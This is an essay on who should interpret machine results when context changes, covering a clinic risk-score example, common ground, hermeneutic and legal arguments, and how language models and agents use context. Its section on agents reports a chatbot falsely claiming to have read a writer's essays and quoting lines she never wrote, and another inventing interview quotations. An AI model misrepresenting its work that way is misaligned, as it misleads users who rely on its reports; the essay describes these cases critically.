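# Who should interpret machine results when the context changes: automated systems or people

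## What it means to place a machine result in context

A machine result is any output of an automated system, such as a score, label, text, translation, proof or piece of code. Placing it in context means deciding what it means and what follows from it in the present situation, including the facts, earlier conversation, purposes, stakes and norms on which its meaning depends. The system worked from the information it had when it ran. Whoever uses the result does so later, sometimes for a purpose nobody had in mind at the time, and has to account for any differences between the two situations. People disagree about whether this task needs a person.

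Iakovlev and Liang (2024) give a medical example in *The Value of Context*. A fasting patient has dizziness and an electrolyte imbalance (an abnormal level of salts such as sodium in the blood), and knowing about the fast may change what both findings mean. They pair this with a job applicant who has a history of arrest and is also an environmental activist. In each case, the relevant information can be missing from the fixed list of inputs that an algorithm takes for everyone, while a human evaluator might learn it by talking to the person. They give the patient only one sentence before presenting a theorem about how much such context is worth on average, but the example can be developed further.

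Suppose that a clinic's software takes in the record and returns a score of 0.20, an estimated 20 per cent chance of a kidney disorder. Suppose too that the score is well founded: of every 1,000 patients whose records show both findings, 200 have the disorder. Of those 1,000 patients, 100 are fasting, and only 5 of the 100 have it. The software has estimated

P(disorder | findings) = 200/1,000 = 0.20,

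and the doctor needs

P(disorder | findings, fasting) = 5/100 = 0.05.

The software calculated the score correctly from the record, but the score is four times too high for the patient. An engineer who checked the software would find nothing to fix.

### Producing, placing and acting

Three steps lead from the patient's record to what happens to the patient. First, the software produces a score. Next, a person or an automated system places the score in context, for instance by deciding that the patient's fast probably explains the dizziness and that the score overstates the danger. Then someone acts, such as by booking a specialist, repeating the blood test, or sending the patient home.

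Doctors can agree on one of these steps and differ on another. Two doctors may agree that the fast explains the findings, but one may send the patient home with advice to eat while the other keeps her for treatment, since an imbalance can need correcting whatever caused it. Two others may order the same repeat test for unrelated reasons, one because of the fast and the other out of distrust of the laboratory. So no one can tell from a bad outcome alone which step failed.

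Placing is also easy to overlook because people often do it in advance. Suppose the clinic sets its software to book a kidney specialist for every patient who scores above 0.15. The fasting patient scores 0.20, and the software makes the booking without anyone looking at the score. The manager who chose 0.15 did the placing months earlier, by deciding what a score like that would mean for every patient, fasting or not.

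### Interpretive work and interpretation

Placing a result in context involves a process and an outcome, and the difference matters for any rule about who should do it. *How Much Can AI Understand?* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2026), a paper on software that helps groups follow long discussions, based on studies of experienced Wikipedia editors, defines interpretation as the meaning someone finally arrives at. It defines interpretive work as the process of selecting, ordering and connecting material to get there. The paper gauges a system's share of this work by how far the system alters the raw data according to what matters for the final interpretation. A summary that lightly condenses a discussion involves little interpretive work, while one that keeps only the points the system has ranked as important involves a great deal, so the reader does less of the work and has to trust the system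 more.

Suppose the patient's record has forty lines, and one is a nurse's note that the patient has eaten nothing since Sunday. The software shows the doctor the dizziness, the blood result and the score, but omits the note, which would have changed the doctor's interpretation. This would still comply with a hospital policy that reserves the final interpretation for a human, because the doctor is the one interpreting the result.

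Cho and colleagues hold that an AI system performs interpretive work in any task, whether or not its designers or users notice. That seems right even for a bare score, since somebody chose which columns of data to use in calculating it. Their boundary between the system's interpretive work and the person's is harder to maintain when a summary leaves only one reading open, because the person who "arrives at" that reading has done little more than approve it.

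The similar phrase "interpretive labour" has other uses. In *Dead Zones of the Imagination*, the anthropologist Graeber (2012) uses it for the work of imagining other people's points of view, which he argues falls mostly on subordinates. When something goes badly wrong in a restaurant kitchen, the boss tends to impose a quick story, and the workers have to find out what really happened. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) use it for the effort that goes into explaining and understanding research. An author who skimps on the explanation leaves more work for every reader. Both uses concern who has to make an effort to understand, and neither is specific to machine results.

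### Context that was missing and context that changed

If the patient was already fasting when the nurse drew the blood, the software lacked that context from the start. The fast is then private context, meaning relevant information that a person has and the machine was not given. An extra field on the form or a question at the front desk would fix the problem. Iakovlev and Liang point out that people cannot supply a characteristic that the algorithm does not take as an input. That is true of a formula with fixed fields, but a system that accepts free text can receive the sentence "I have been fasting since Sunday", as a doctor can, if somebody thinks to supply it.

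Now suppose she ate normally until Monday's blood test and began fasting on Tuesday. This is a context change, a difference between the context in which the software produced the result and the context in which the doctor uses it. Monday's form could not have recorded the fast, because it had not started. Nor can the fast explain Monday's imbalance, and the figure of 0.05 does not apply to her because it described people who were already fasting when tested. Her salts were already abnormal and she has since stopped eating, which makes her case more urgent. Someone told only that "the patient is fasting", without the date the fast began, cannot tell whether to discount the score or to hurry.

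Much besides the state of one patient can change. Some invented variations on the clinic:

- Facts: the patient starts eating again, and by Thursday her blood no longer matches Monday's values.
- Statistical relations: a fasting diet catches on in the town, until 600 of every 1,000 patients with both findings are fasting. If the rates within each group stay as they were, the share with a kidney disorder falls from 20 per cent to about 12. The software goes on returning 0.20, and no single record looks odd.
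- The conversation: a doctor asks the software whether the patient can "carry on", meaning with her tablets, and the answer is yes. By the time the doctor reads the answer aloud, the patient has asked about her fast.
- Purposes: an insurer gets hold of a score that the clinic used for ordering its waiting list, and sets a premium by it.
- Stakes: a surgeon schedules an operation for the next morning. A one-in-twenty chance of a kidney disorder, which had seemed to call for a telephone call next week, now calls for a test tonight.
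- The meaning of words: the clinic redefines "urgent" from "within the week" to "within the day", while last month's labels still read "urgent".
- Norms: the ward adopts a rule that a fasting patient needs a second blood test before going home, so a score that used to be low enough for discharge no longer settles the matter.

Norms are especially hard to account for, because groups write down only part of them. Wikipedia has extensive policies and guidelines, but Cho and colleagues describe how its editors apply them through implicit conventions that their informal essays only partly capture. People's standing in a group is also context. Members of a project team may know that an argument comes from an important stakeholder to whom the team usually defers. A newcomer who reads a machine summary of the arguments alone will probably miss this until a senior colleague explains it.

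### Common ground

In a conversation, a good deal of the context consists of what the parties take for granted together. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave this the model that most later work starts from. It uses possible worlds, complete ways that things might be. A proposition sorts these worlds into those where it is true and those where it is false, as Sider explains in *Stalnaker on Assertion*. Let C be the set of worlds that the parties still treat as open. To assert a proposition p is to propose throwing out the worlds in which p is false, and if the others accept the statement, what remains is

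C′ = C ∩ p,

the worlds that were open before and in which p is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) has a simple instance. Betty and Barney agree that the day will be dry and have not settled whether it will be warm enough to swim. Betty reads a forecast of 24°C and tells Barney that it will be. The worlds that are dry and too cold drop out.

Events can narrow the set without anyone speaking. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) imagines two people sitting together when the power fails. Each sees the lights go out and knows the other has seen it. If they already took for granted that clocks stop when the lights go out, they now also take for granted that the clocks have stopped.

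A set of worlds is not enough to define common ground, because the same set could describe information that two people merely happen to share. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately about her visit, each knows she is coming, but neither can assume the other knows. Stalnaker's 2002 definition adds the parties' attitudes. A proposition is common ground in a group if all accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. Accepting something means treating it as true, which people can do without believing it. For example, Bob may accept Alice's phrase "the man drinking a martini" even though he knows the glass holds Perrier, because he can tell whom she means.

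This definition continues without end. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts 30 propositions for two people after only four levels, and 340 for four people, far more than anyone could check in their head. It also describes a simpler version, due to David Lewis, in which common ground rests on some public basis. For example, two people agree aloud to meet at the British Museum at noon. Both know they made the agreement, and from it each can infer that the other knows this too, and what they both expect. A list on a screen that two people are looking at together can also serve as such a basis.

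Context includes more than common ground. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a marble in a speaker's pocket is part of the context of every conversation he has, but it becomes common ground only once he reveals it. Similarly, the patient's fast affects her body from the first day but enters the common ground with her doctor only when she mentions it. They then rule out the possibility that she is eating normally. The score does not change, because the software computed it before they ruled that out.

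An instruction can become wrong even if its wording doesn't change. Suppose an assistant, human or machine, compares three treatment plans listed in the order A, B, C, and at 10:00 writes to the doctor, "take the second option", meaning B. At 10:20 someone sorts the list by cost, and the order becomes B, A, C. When the doctor opens the message at 10:30, the second option is A.

The message should tell the doctor which of three plans, A, B or C, to take. "Second" meant B on the list the assistant was using when it wrote the message, but it means A on the list now on the screen. Either reading leaves exactly one plan, so the doctor has no sense that anything is missing. The doctor takes A, even though the plans are no better or worse than they were at ten and the comparison that favoured B may have been faultless.

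Stalnaker calls a context defective when the parties take different things for granted, and he notes that they may all be unaware of the defect. Some changes do no harm. If the new order had been C, B, A, "second" would still have picked out B. Noticing a change may also not be enough to recover what a message meant. If the doctor can see that somebody re-sorted the list at twenty past ten but cannot see the old order, the message is unsafe to follow and its meaning is still unknown. In a parallel example from Stalnaker, Alice gestures vaguely towards several women and says "she is the senior senator from California." Bob can tell that she means one of them, but not which one.

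In conversation, Bob can ask what was meant. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes a real exchange in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She checks the phrase ("Have a car?") and answers only after he confirms it. This checking is called grounding, and it aims for understanding that is good enough for the purpose. Newspaper reporters cannot check with their readers, so they have to guess what those readers take for granted. Someone using a stored score or message, or reading "165 pounds" on a bathroom scale, has to guess in much the same way. If the assistant is still available, the doctor can ask which order its message referred to, but the answer will be useful only if the assistant has kept the list it worked from.

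Stalnaker defines common ground in terms of acceptance and belief, and whether software has either is an open question. The mix-up over the list does not depend on the answer. To avoid the error, someone or something has to compare the list order for which the assistant wrote the message with the order on the screen.

### Four answers

Some hold that people must interpret machine results, because only those who live in a situation can understand what a result means there. Others hold that machines can interpret results too, given the information, and that the fasting patient reveals only a gap in the inputs. A third position is that a person must answer for the interpretation, whoever or whatever makes it. A fourth is to divide the work, giving people and machines the parts that each does better.

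## The view that interpretation needs people who live in the situation

Hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, began with the reading of scripture, law and the Greek and Roman classics. German philosophers of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries turned it into an account of understanding in general, and most arguments for the view that people must interpret machine results come from them. Those who hold this view think that to work out what something means here and now, an interpreter must already belong to the situation, with a past, a language shared with others and something to do. This concerns them more than missing data or wrong answers. On this view, a machine could have every fact about the fasting patient and still have no standpoint from which some facts matter more than others.

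### The hermeneutic circle

A reader needs the words to understand a sentence, but also needs some idea of the sentence to decide what the words mean. The same is true of a sentence and the letter it appears in, and of a letter and its writer's life. Philosophers call this mutual dependence the hermeneutic circle. In *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, Razeghi (2026) credits Friedrich Schleiermacher (1768–1834) with putting it at the centre of a general theory of interpretation. Schleiermacher thought the circle was harmless because understanding improves as the reader moves back and forth between the parts and the whole.

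The doctor reading the patient's record also moves back and forth between the details and her idea of the whole. Dizziness and abnormal salts suggest a kidney disorder, so she skims over a line about water tablets. Then she reads the nurse's note that the patient has eaten nothing since Sunday, and her idea of the whole changes. She returns to the dizziness, which now seems to come from hunger, and to the tablets, which now look risky for someone who is not eating.

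Martin Heidegger argued that interpretation always starts from a grasp of things that people gain by living among them, before they put any of it into words. His student Hans-Georg Gadamer called such starting points prejudices, in the old sense of judgements made beforehand, and held that nobody could understand anything without them. Prejudices can also mislead, so in *Truth and Method* (1960) Gadamer warns interpreters against arbitrary fancies and unnoticed habits of thought, and tells them to keep looking at the thing itself.

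### Understanding as applying

Gadamer holds that understanding a text includes seeing how it applies to one's own situation. He denies that understanding and application are two stages, in which a judge, for example, would first learn what a statute means and then apply it to the defendant.

Gadamer takes his model from Aristotle's account of moral knowledge, which *Truth and Method* contrasts with a craftsman's skill. A carpenter has the plan of a table before he starts. If the wood is poor, he may have to settle for less than the plan, but he learns nothing from this about what the table should have been. A judge who declines to apply the full rigour of a law because that would be wrong in the case before her is "finding the better law", as Gadamer puts it, rather than settling for less. What is right depends partly on the case, so she could not have known all of it beforehand.

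If Gadamer is right, understanding a machine result includes placing it in its situation, so a doctor who can recite the score but does not know what to do about it has not yet understood it. This seems too strong for a number like 0.20, because the share of patients with such records who have the disorder does not depend on who reads the score or why. The claim is more plausible for results stated in evaluative words. If the software labels a patient "fit to go home", nobody can tell what the label commits the clinic to without asking what her home is like and who else is there.

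Emilio Betti, an Italian historian and theorist of law, objected early on that Gadamer's account allowed "subjective arbitrariness". A reader who applies the text to herself may find only her own concerns in it, and Gadamer supplies no reliable test of whether she has understood correctly. Betti wanted explicit canons of interpretation, such as attention to the author's original intentions. Liakos (2022), in *TM II.2.2*, a commentary on Gadamer's chapter about application, replies that a reader is accountable both to what the text claims and to her own involvement with it, and that no set of rules can state this standard. This answers the charge that any interpretation is acceptable, but it gives an outsider no rule for checking whether an interpreter, whether machine or person, has met the standard.

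### Why rules run out

Gadamer's judge suggests a more general argument, which does not depend on the rest of his philosophy.

1. A rule is general, and a case is particular. Someone has to decide whether the case falls under the rule.
2. A second rule might say how to apply the first. It is general as well, so someone has to decide how to apply it.
3. A third rule would need the same help, and so would every rule after it.
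4. People nevertheless apply rules all the time, mostly without hesitation. So the series ends somewhere.
5. Whatever ends it cannot be one more rule.

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that applying rules takes judgement. A physician or a judge, he wrote, may know many excellent rules and still apply them badly. He considered judgement a talent that people can practise on examples but cannot learn from instructions.

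In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a pupil learns to continue a series by adding 2. The teacher tests him on numbers up to 1,000 and finds no mistakes. When asked to go on, the pupil writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, and believes he is doing the same as before. His earlier answers fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". The pupil can also take any explanation the teacher offers in an unexpected way. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not a further interpretation of it. This grasp shows in what people do and rests on training and custom, just as a signpost guides walkers only where people have a practice of following signposts.

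The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example, a rule that forbids vehicles in the park. The rule plainly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy motor car. General words have a core of clear cases and a fringe where ordinary usage does not settle whether they apply, a feature Hart called open texture. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he noted that canons of interpretation, of the kind Betti wanted, cannot remove this uncertainty because they also contain general words that need interpreting, which is the second step of the regress.

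Hart also explained that more careful drafting would not help, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not settled every question about what they want. The council that banned vehicles had weighed quiet against the convenience of motorists, but not against the pleasure of a child in an electric toy car. When such a case arises, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the aim of the rule more definite.

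Suppose the council puts a camera at the gate, with software that labels what passes through. It correctly labels an ambulance, a mobility scooter and a lorry carrying a new bandstand as "vehicle", but the keeper can't tell from the labels whether to open the gate. Lon Fuller, in his reply to Hart, imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a memorial. The truck fits the dictionary definition of a vehicle, yet people wonder whether the ban on vehicles applies to it, so even clear cases seem to depend on what the rule is for.

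### What matters in a situation

Hubert Dreyfus applied a similar argument to artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A bettor usually looks at a horse's age, past races and jockey. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. An experienced bettor sees that such a fact matters when he comes across it. A program needs a list of relevant facts, which differs for each kind of situation. To tell which kind of situation it is in, the program has to pick out the situation's relevant features, so it faces the same problem again.

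Dreyfus held that people escape this because they never begin with neutral facts. Their bodies, skills and needs make some things stand out and leave the rest in the background. He was writing about programs made of explicit rules, but in the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he considered neural networks, which learn from examples. He granted that they avoid the lists, but he worried that a network can generalise from any set of examples in many ways, and that to generalise as people do it would have to share their needs and emotions and have a body like theirs.

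Brian Cantwell Smith moved the emphasis from bodies to commitment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished "reckoning", the calculation over representations of the world that computers do well, from "judgement", a kind of thought that takes responsibility for fitting the actual situation. Someone with judgement tests a claim against the world rather than the record of it. Smith took up the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn". Software that returns 0.20 for the fasting patient has reckoned correctly, but a doctor with judgement sees that she is about to faint and doubts whether the figure applies to her. Smith argued that neither the methods in use when he wrote nor their proposed successors would produce judgement, though he did not base this on what machines are made of or think that people always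 show judgement themselves.

Literary scholars add that people have already done much interpreting before the machine returns a result. *Interpretation; or, AI's Missing Algorithm*, an essay in the journal *Australian Literary Studies*, follows the media theorist Florian Cramer in arguing that interpretation begins when someone captures the data. Cramer says data analysts treat interpretation as a fault to remove, although their knowledge depends on it. Even if he is right, it remains open whether a person must also interpret the machine's results.

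### Artificial interpretation

Razeghi, a computer scientist, has applied this tradition to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one piece after another. He reserves "hermeneutic understanding" for people, who interpret from within a history they have lived and can answer for their interpretations. He uses "artificial interpretation" for what a model does, which is to turn a prompt, and any documents supplied with it, into a candidate interpretation that a person may take up, revise or reject. The phrase comes from *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI* (2024), in which Demichelis accepts that machines interpret requests but denies that they understand anything. Razeghi supports his view by citing the philosopher Pinell, who argues from Gadamer that language models lack four things that language requires: a grounding in the world, genuine understanding,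 a community of discourse and a historical tradition.

He worries about "interpretive misplacement", in which a reader takes fluent model output as the settled meaning of something, although nobody has declared the sources, scope and values behind the reading, kept other defensible readings in view, or shown which passages support it. Say the park keeper asks a chatbot about mobility scooters and it replies, in one confident sentence, that the by-law prohibits them. The keeper does not learn which version of the by-law the answer relies on, or that a lawyer might class the scooter with wheelchairs. He may turn someone away because of an answer that was only one possible reading.

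The diagnosis is useful, and it does not depend on whether the interpreter is a person or a machine. A hurried clerk could write the keeper the same sentence, also without sources or alternatives, and the keeper would be just as misled. What Razeghi calls value lock-in is more relevant to changed context. Every deployed model works within a boundary that its operators set through prompts, document collections and policies. As institutions come to depend on that configuration, they may treat it as a tradition, and it stays the same while the people around it change. Human traditions can also become rigid, but according to Gadamer their members keep reinterpreting them as they use them.

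### The letter from qualitative researchers

In October 2025, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues acted on this view by publishing *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, an open letter in the name of 419 experienced researchers from 32 countries. Qualitative researchers study material such as interviews and conversations without reducing it to numbers. In reflexive analysis, they label passages with short codes, group the codes into themes, and treat their own background and reactions as part of the inquiry. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, two of the letter's five authors, devised the best-known procedure for this kind of thematic analysis.

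Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, lists the letter's three reasons: generative AI cannot make meaning, people should do qualitative research, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for it. The letter describes the last objection as more ethical than methodological. Its ban covers every phase of analysis, "including initial coding". This is consistent, since choosing which passages to code is already interpretation.

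A separate position paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* (2025), also advises against the technology, mainly because it weakens the rigour of the research. Most published replies to the letter dispute how far the ban goes. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) compare AI with the software that qualitative researchers already use, and accept its use under the researcher's close control. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about meaning and bias but does not think they justify rejecting every use; she would ask whether the AI or the researcher leads the analysis. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* argues that a model can suggest alternative readings and find cases that contradict a researcher's interpretation, but leaves the final judgement with a person. Goh (2026),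 in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, is harsher, and has an interest in the outcome as the founder of an AI platform for such research.

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, re-examined a study in which Jowsey and several colleagues had asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to analyse five open datasets. One dataset contained interviews with 12 parents and 21 practitioners about parenting and mental health, from which the original researchers had drawn ten themes. Copilot found eight, all about the parents. It invented seven of its eight quotations and altered the other. De Paoli thought the test was badly designed because the team had given Copilot all the transcripts and all the phases of analysis in a single prompt. He divided the same material into smaller tasks for OpenAI's GPT-4o and obtained 273 coded quotations,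 with themes covering both groups. He checked 21 of the quotations and traced them all to the transcripts, though the model had shortened four.

So the invented quotations were a fault of one system and one way of using it. What else the second test shows is less clear, because De Paoli checked only about one quotation in thirteen, on one dataset, and did not write up a full analysis. He also broke up the task, wrote the prompts and told the model how many sub-themes to produce, and he openly describes the thing under study as a hybrid of person and model. His results count against the claim that AI has no use in the early phases, but they do not show a model carrying out the kind of analysis the letter defends, in which the researcher's own position is part of the finding. However well a model sorts quotations, it cannot supply an account of how this interviewer, with her own history, came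 to hear these parents as she did. But this limit follows from what the method is meant to report, and there is no similar reason for a doctor's own history to figure in the reading of a blood test.

### Could training end the regress?

The regress argument is awkward for those who use it to favor people, because people have no endless supply of rules either. Kant's physician improves by working through examples, and Wittgenstein's pupil by practice and correction. A language model also gets its habits from examples, first from a vast body of writing and then usually from people's ratings of its answers. If trained practice ends the regress for people, it might also end it for language models. The argument still counts against machines made only of explicit rules, such as the clinic's instruction to book a specialist for every score above 0.15, but it does not by itself count against a trained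 network.

The regress concerns someone who consults a general rule and must decide whether it covers a case. The arithmetic inside a network is not a rule of that kind, and neither is the chemistry of the keeper's brain. One reply is that a network still consists of rules, since it only multiplies and adds numbers, but those rules do not mention vehicles or parks.

A better reply uses the pupil who wrote 1,004, whose example shows that agreement on every case so far is compatible with disagreement on the next. Wittgenstein thought that human pupils almost always go on to 1,002 partly because of training and partly because people react alike to begin with. For example, they follow a pointing hand towards the fingertip, not back along the arm. A model comes to the examples without those shared reactions, so it might match people on every case in training and testing and then differ from them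 on a new one. A change of context brings such new cases. This is a reason not to infer too much from past agreement, but it does not show that a model must go wrong. People can find out whether it does by trying new cases.

People also keep learning from practice after their training ends. A new park keeper who turns away a wheelchair user is corrected that afternoon and does better the next day. A model whose settings stay fixed will repeat the mistake unless someone gives it the correction or a record of it to consult. Engineers can reduce this difference between many machines and most employees.

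Attempts to prove more have a poor record. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith (2019) argued on mathematical grounds that no machine could master human dialogue in its full generality. They thought there could never be enough data, and that what speakers leave implicit cannot be fully recovered from what they say. Their practical standard was a machine that could talk about an open-ended range of topics without special effort from the person. OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later, and millions of people now have such conversations with machines. Landgrebe and Smith could still insist on "full generality", but few human speakers would pass that test, and the argument was supposed to explain why machines would remain confined to narrow tasks.

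### What the word "understanding" settles

Razeghi calls his division between understanding and artificial interpretation a terminological distinction, and says that his central question is not whether models understand. Other writers describe the same systems differently, including Truman, whose term "digital hermeneuts" Razeghi mentions but declines to use. A definition cannot establish that the clinic needs a doctor to read the score, because the software gives the patient the same advice whatever it is called.

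The definition matters to the task only if there is reason to think that readings go wrong without the quality the word names. Demichelis suggests that this quality is feeling. Some pupils recite a lesson perfectly without ever having had the moment of "Got it!", and a computer, which cannot feel, never will have it. The feeling is real, but people also have it when they are mistaken. A doctor may have it on concluding that the fast caused the dizziness, when the cause is an ear infection. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil has understood sets a problem that was not in the lesson, and gives the result more weight than the pupil's feeling of having understood. De Paoli wants to judge machines in the same way, by what they produce under known conditions.

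That test suits questions whose answers someone can check independently of the interpreter. To hold more widely, the view that only people can interpret must rest on people's stakes in the outcome, their bodies or their membership of a community.

### Stakes, bodies and membership

Gadamer argues from stakes in *Truth and Method*, where he says that a person who gives good advice thinks along with the other "as if he too were affected" rather than judging from a distance. "As if" means that the adviser need not have a real stake. Courts remove judges who stand to gain from a case, and doctors generally avoid treating their own families, because a personal stake can distort a reading as easily as sharpen it. Smith asks for something closer to conscientiousness, a concern that the claim be true of the patient and not only of the record. Conscientious people go back and check, or say that something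 looks odd. If a machine did those things as reliably without any concern, the patient would be no worse off, so the argument depends on whether machines do them.

But stakes also matter because people may not know how they weigh them until they face a choice. Suppose the patient has a one-in-twenty chance of a kidney disorder and can either spend the night in hospital or go home to a child who is afraid of being alone. What the figure means for her depends on how she weighs the two, and no form could have collected her answer on Monday because she had not yet reached one. Gadamer makes the general point that people do not fully settle their ends before looking for means. This argument holds, but it supports a role in the interpretation only for the patient, not for the doctor, who does not have to make this choice about their own night.

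Dreyfus's argument from bodies has weakened since he made it. The bettor in his example can see that the allergy matters without ever having had hay fever, because he has heard about it from others. Much of what people first learned through their bodies has been written down, and language models have read much of it. Some of it has not, because people don't bother to write down what everyone with a body knows. Someone in the room can also see the patient sway, but a model that misses this lacks only information, which a camera might supply. Razeghi replies that sensors and document searches give a model only an anchor that is "designed rather than lived". That is true, but it is also true of a thermometer, which still measures temperature. Dreyfus's argument now amounts to a prediction that systems without human needs will sometimes treat the wrong things as important, and this needs testing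 case by case.

Arguments for having community members interpret results tend to combine two separate reasons. The first is that members know the unwritten rules, although many people lack this knowledge. A doctor in her first week may have less information about how the ward treats fasting patients than software that has processed ten years of its notes. The second is that members help decide what the rules will be. When the toy car arrives at the park, the council has to choose between the child and the quiet because no answer exists yet, and its choice makes the rule more definite. A machine might predict that choice perfectly, but its prediction, like an accurate opinion poll before an election, would not be the decision itself.

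A council can make a machine's label binding, as the clinic manager did when she chose 0.15. Hart warned about the drawback of settling such matters in advance. The council would be deciding before it had seen the toy car and thought about the child. It might instead let a language model rule on each case as it comes, so nobody has to decide in advance. But the model's training would determine how much weight children's games get against quiet, and park users would learn this by reading the rulings.

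## The view that machines interpret and lack only information

Many engineers see the fasting patient as a simple case. The software gave her a misleading score because nobody had entered the fast, and a doctor who didn't know about the fast would have misread the score too. On this view, every failure to interpret a result in context comes from missing information, which people can supply.

People can test this view by finding a case in which a doctor interprets a result correctly and a machine does not, then giving the machine every fact the doctor used and running it again. If the machine now gets the case right, it lacked only information. If it still gets the case wrong, it lacks something else as well, even if nobody can say what.

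The test suits systems that accept free text, such as language models. If someone tells a model that the patient began fasting the day after her blood test, it should treat the case as more urgent. A model that interprets poorly would discount the score because the word "fasting" appears.

### How a language model uses context

A language model represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. At first, the list for "fast" is the same whether the text is about hunger or cars. The model then uses a calculation called attention to adjust the list to fit the surrounding text.

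For each token the model computes three more lists, a query, a key and a value, using multipliers that it learned in training. To adjust "fast", it multiplies the query for "fast" by the key of each token up to that point, which gives a score for how much each of those tokens should count. It converts the scores into weights, w, that add up to 1, and uses them to mix the values, v, into the old list:

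new list = old list + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, the first for food and the second for speed, and "fast" started at (1, 1). In "she has stopped eating and begun a fast", let "eating" have a weight of 0.6 and a value of (2, 0), and let the other tokens add nothing. The new list for "fast" is (1 + 0.6 × 2, 1) = (2.2, 1), which leans towards food. In "her new car is fast", the same weight on "car", with a value of (0, 2), gives (1, 2.2).

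Real lists contain thousands of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning, and the model repeats the adjustment through dozens of layers. By the later layers, the list for "eating" already includes information from "stopped", so the list for "fast" draws on both words. The model uses the final list for the last token to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

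None of this alters the multipliers. The sentence "I have been fasting since Sunday" affects the answer only while it remains in the input, so engineers work hard on what goes into the input. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and pastes them into the input. Memory usually works similarly, using notes saved from earlier conversations. In tool use, the model writes a request, such as a database query, in a format the surrounding program recognises. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the input.

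### Agents that gather their own context

An agent is a language model that makes such requests repeatedly, choosing each one based on earlier results. Suppose the clinic asks an agent what to do about the score of 0.20. The agent might request the nursing notes and find that the patient has eaten nothing since Sunday. It might then check whether the blood test was taken before or after she stopped eating, and message the ward to ask whether she has eaten since. The agent can find out about the fast even if nobody designed a form with a box for it.

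Programmers in 2026 routinely use agents of this kind. A programmer who reports a fault does not have to say which file it is in, because the agent can search the project for the error message, open the files that contain it, change one and run the tests.

Much depends on whether the system looks up the information it needs. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss two cases from 2025. The columnist Ezra Klein gave OpenAI's GPT-5 his children's details and asked it for a camp on two odd days. It listed almost a dozen real camps, and he enrolled his children in one. The writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help her choose which to send to a literary agent. It did not retrieve the essays, but it called the first one "stunning". When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it claimed to have read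 every word and quoted lines that she had never written.

Those who think machines lack only information would easily fix Guinzburg's case by giving the system the text of her essays. That would probably have improved its comments a good deal. But the system had the links without the text, and it did not report that the text was missing. Guinzburg noticed the gap only because she knew her own essays.

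### Context machines

Some humanities scholars describe this processing as interpretation. *Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026), a paper written with computer scientists, describes generative AI systems as "context machines" because their basic task is to work out what should come next given the current context. It treats attention as an instance of the hermeneutic circle, since the model adjusts each token in light of the whole sequence and the sequence in light of its tokens.

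The comparison is only partly right. The layers do go over the text repeatedly, but in the models behind most chatbots, attention lets each token draw only on earlier tokens, not later ones. After reading the nurse's note, the doctor went back to the line about water tablets and saw it differently. A model that reads the line about the tablets first does not revise its numbers for that line when it reaches the note. The tokens after the note, including those of the answer, draw on both lines, which can lead to the same conclusion as the doctor's. A system that writes out its reasoning before answering comes closer to rereading, since it can restate the line about the tablets after reading the note.

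Kommers and colleagues name three challenges for any such system. Situatedness means that an artefact has meaning only in some context. A reader of *Huckleberry Finn* today, for example, relates to it differently from a reader in nineteenth-century America. Plurality means that communities can hold different readings, with no single correct one. Ambiguity means that readings conflict, and that leaving the conflict open is sometimes better. A program has to decide whether "light" refers to brightness or weight, but a poem loses much of its interest if all its ambiguities are resolved. The clinic can leave less ambiguity unresolved than a reader of poetry can, because the patient must either stay or go home.

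They also find plurality in the mechanics of a model, which allows several legitimate next tokens. This seems too generous. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, the probabilities alone do not show whether the split comes from two defensible readings of a by-law or from some quirk in how the user phrased the question.

Kommers and colleagues hold that machines interpret, but not as people do, and they warn against crediting machines with human intentions. They also want people to take part in evaluation. They propose tests that run over several exchanges, study people and systems together, and take account of the culture in which people will use the output. This follows from their view of plurality, since an answer key cannot settle whether a reading is good if it suits one community and not another. So they support the claim that machines interpret, but do not accept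 that a machine with enough information could do without people.

### Cappelen and Dever's stronger claim

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further. In *Going Whole Hog*, they argue that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans. They start from what they call simple observations: when asked for the capital of France, ChatGPT understands the question and answers correctly, and it also makes suggestions, tells jokes and corrects its mistakes when people point them out.

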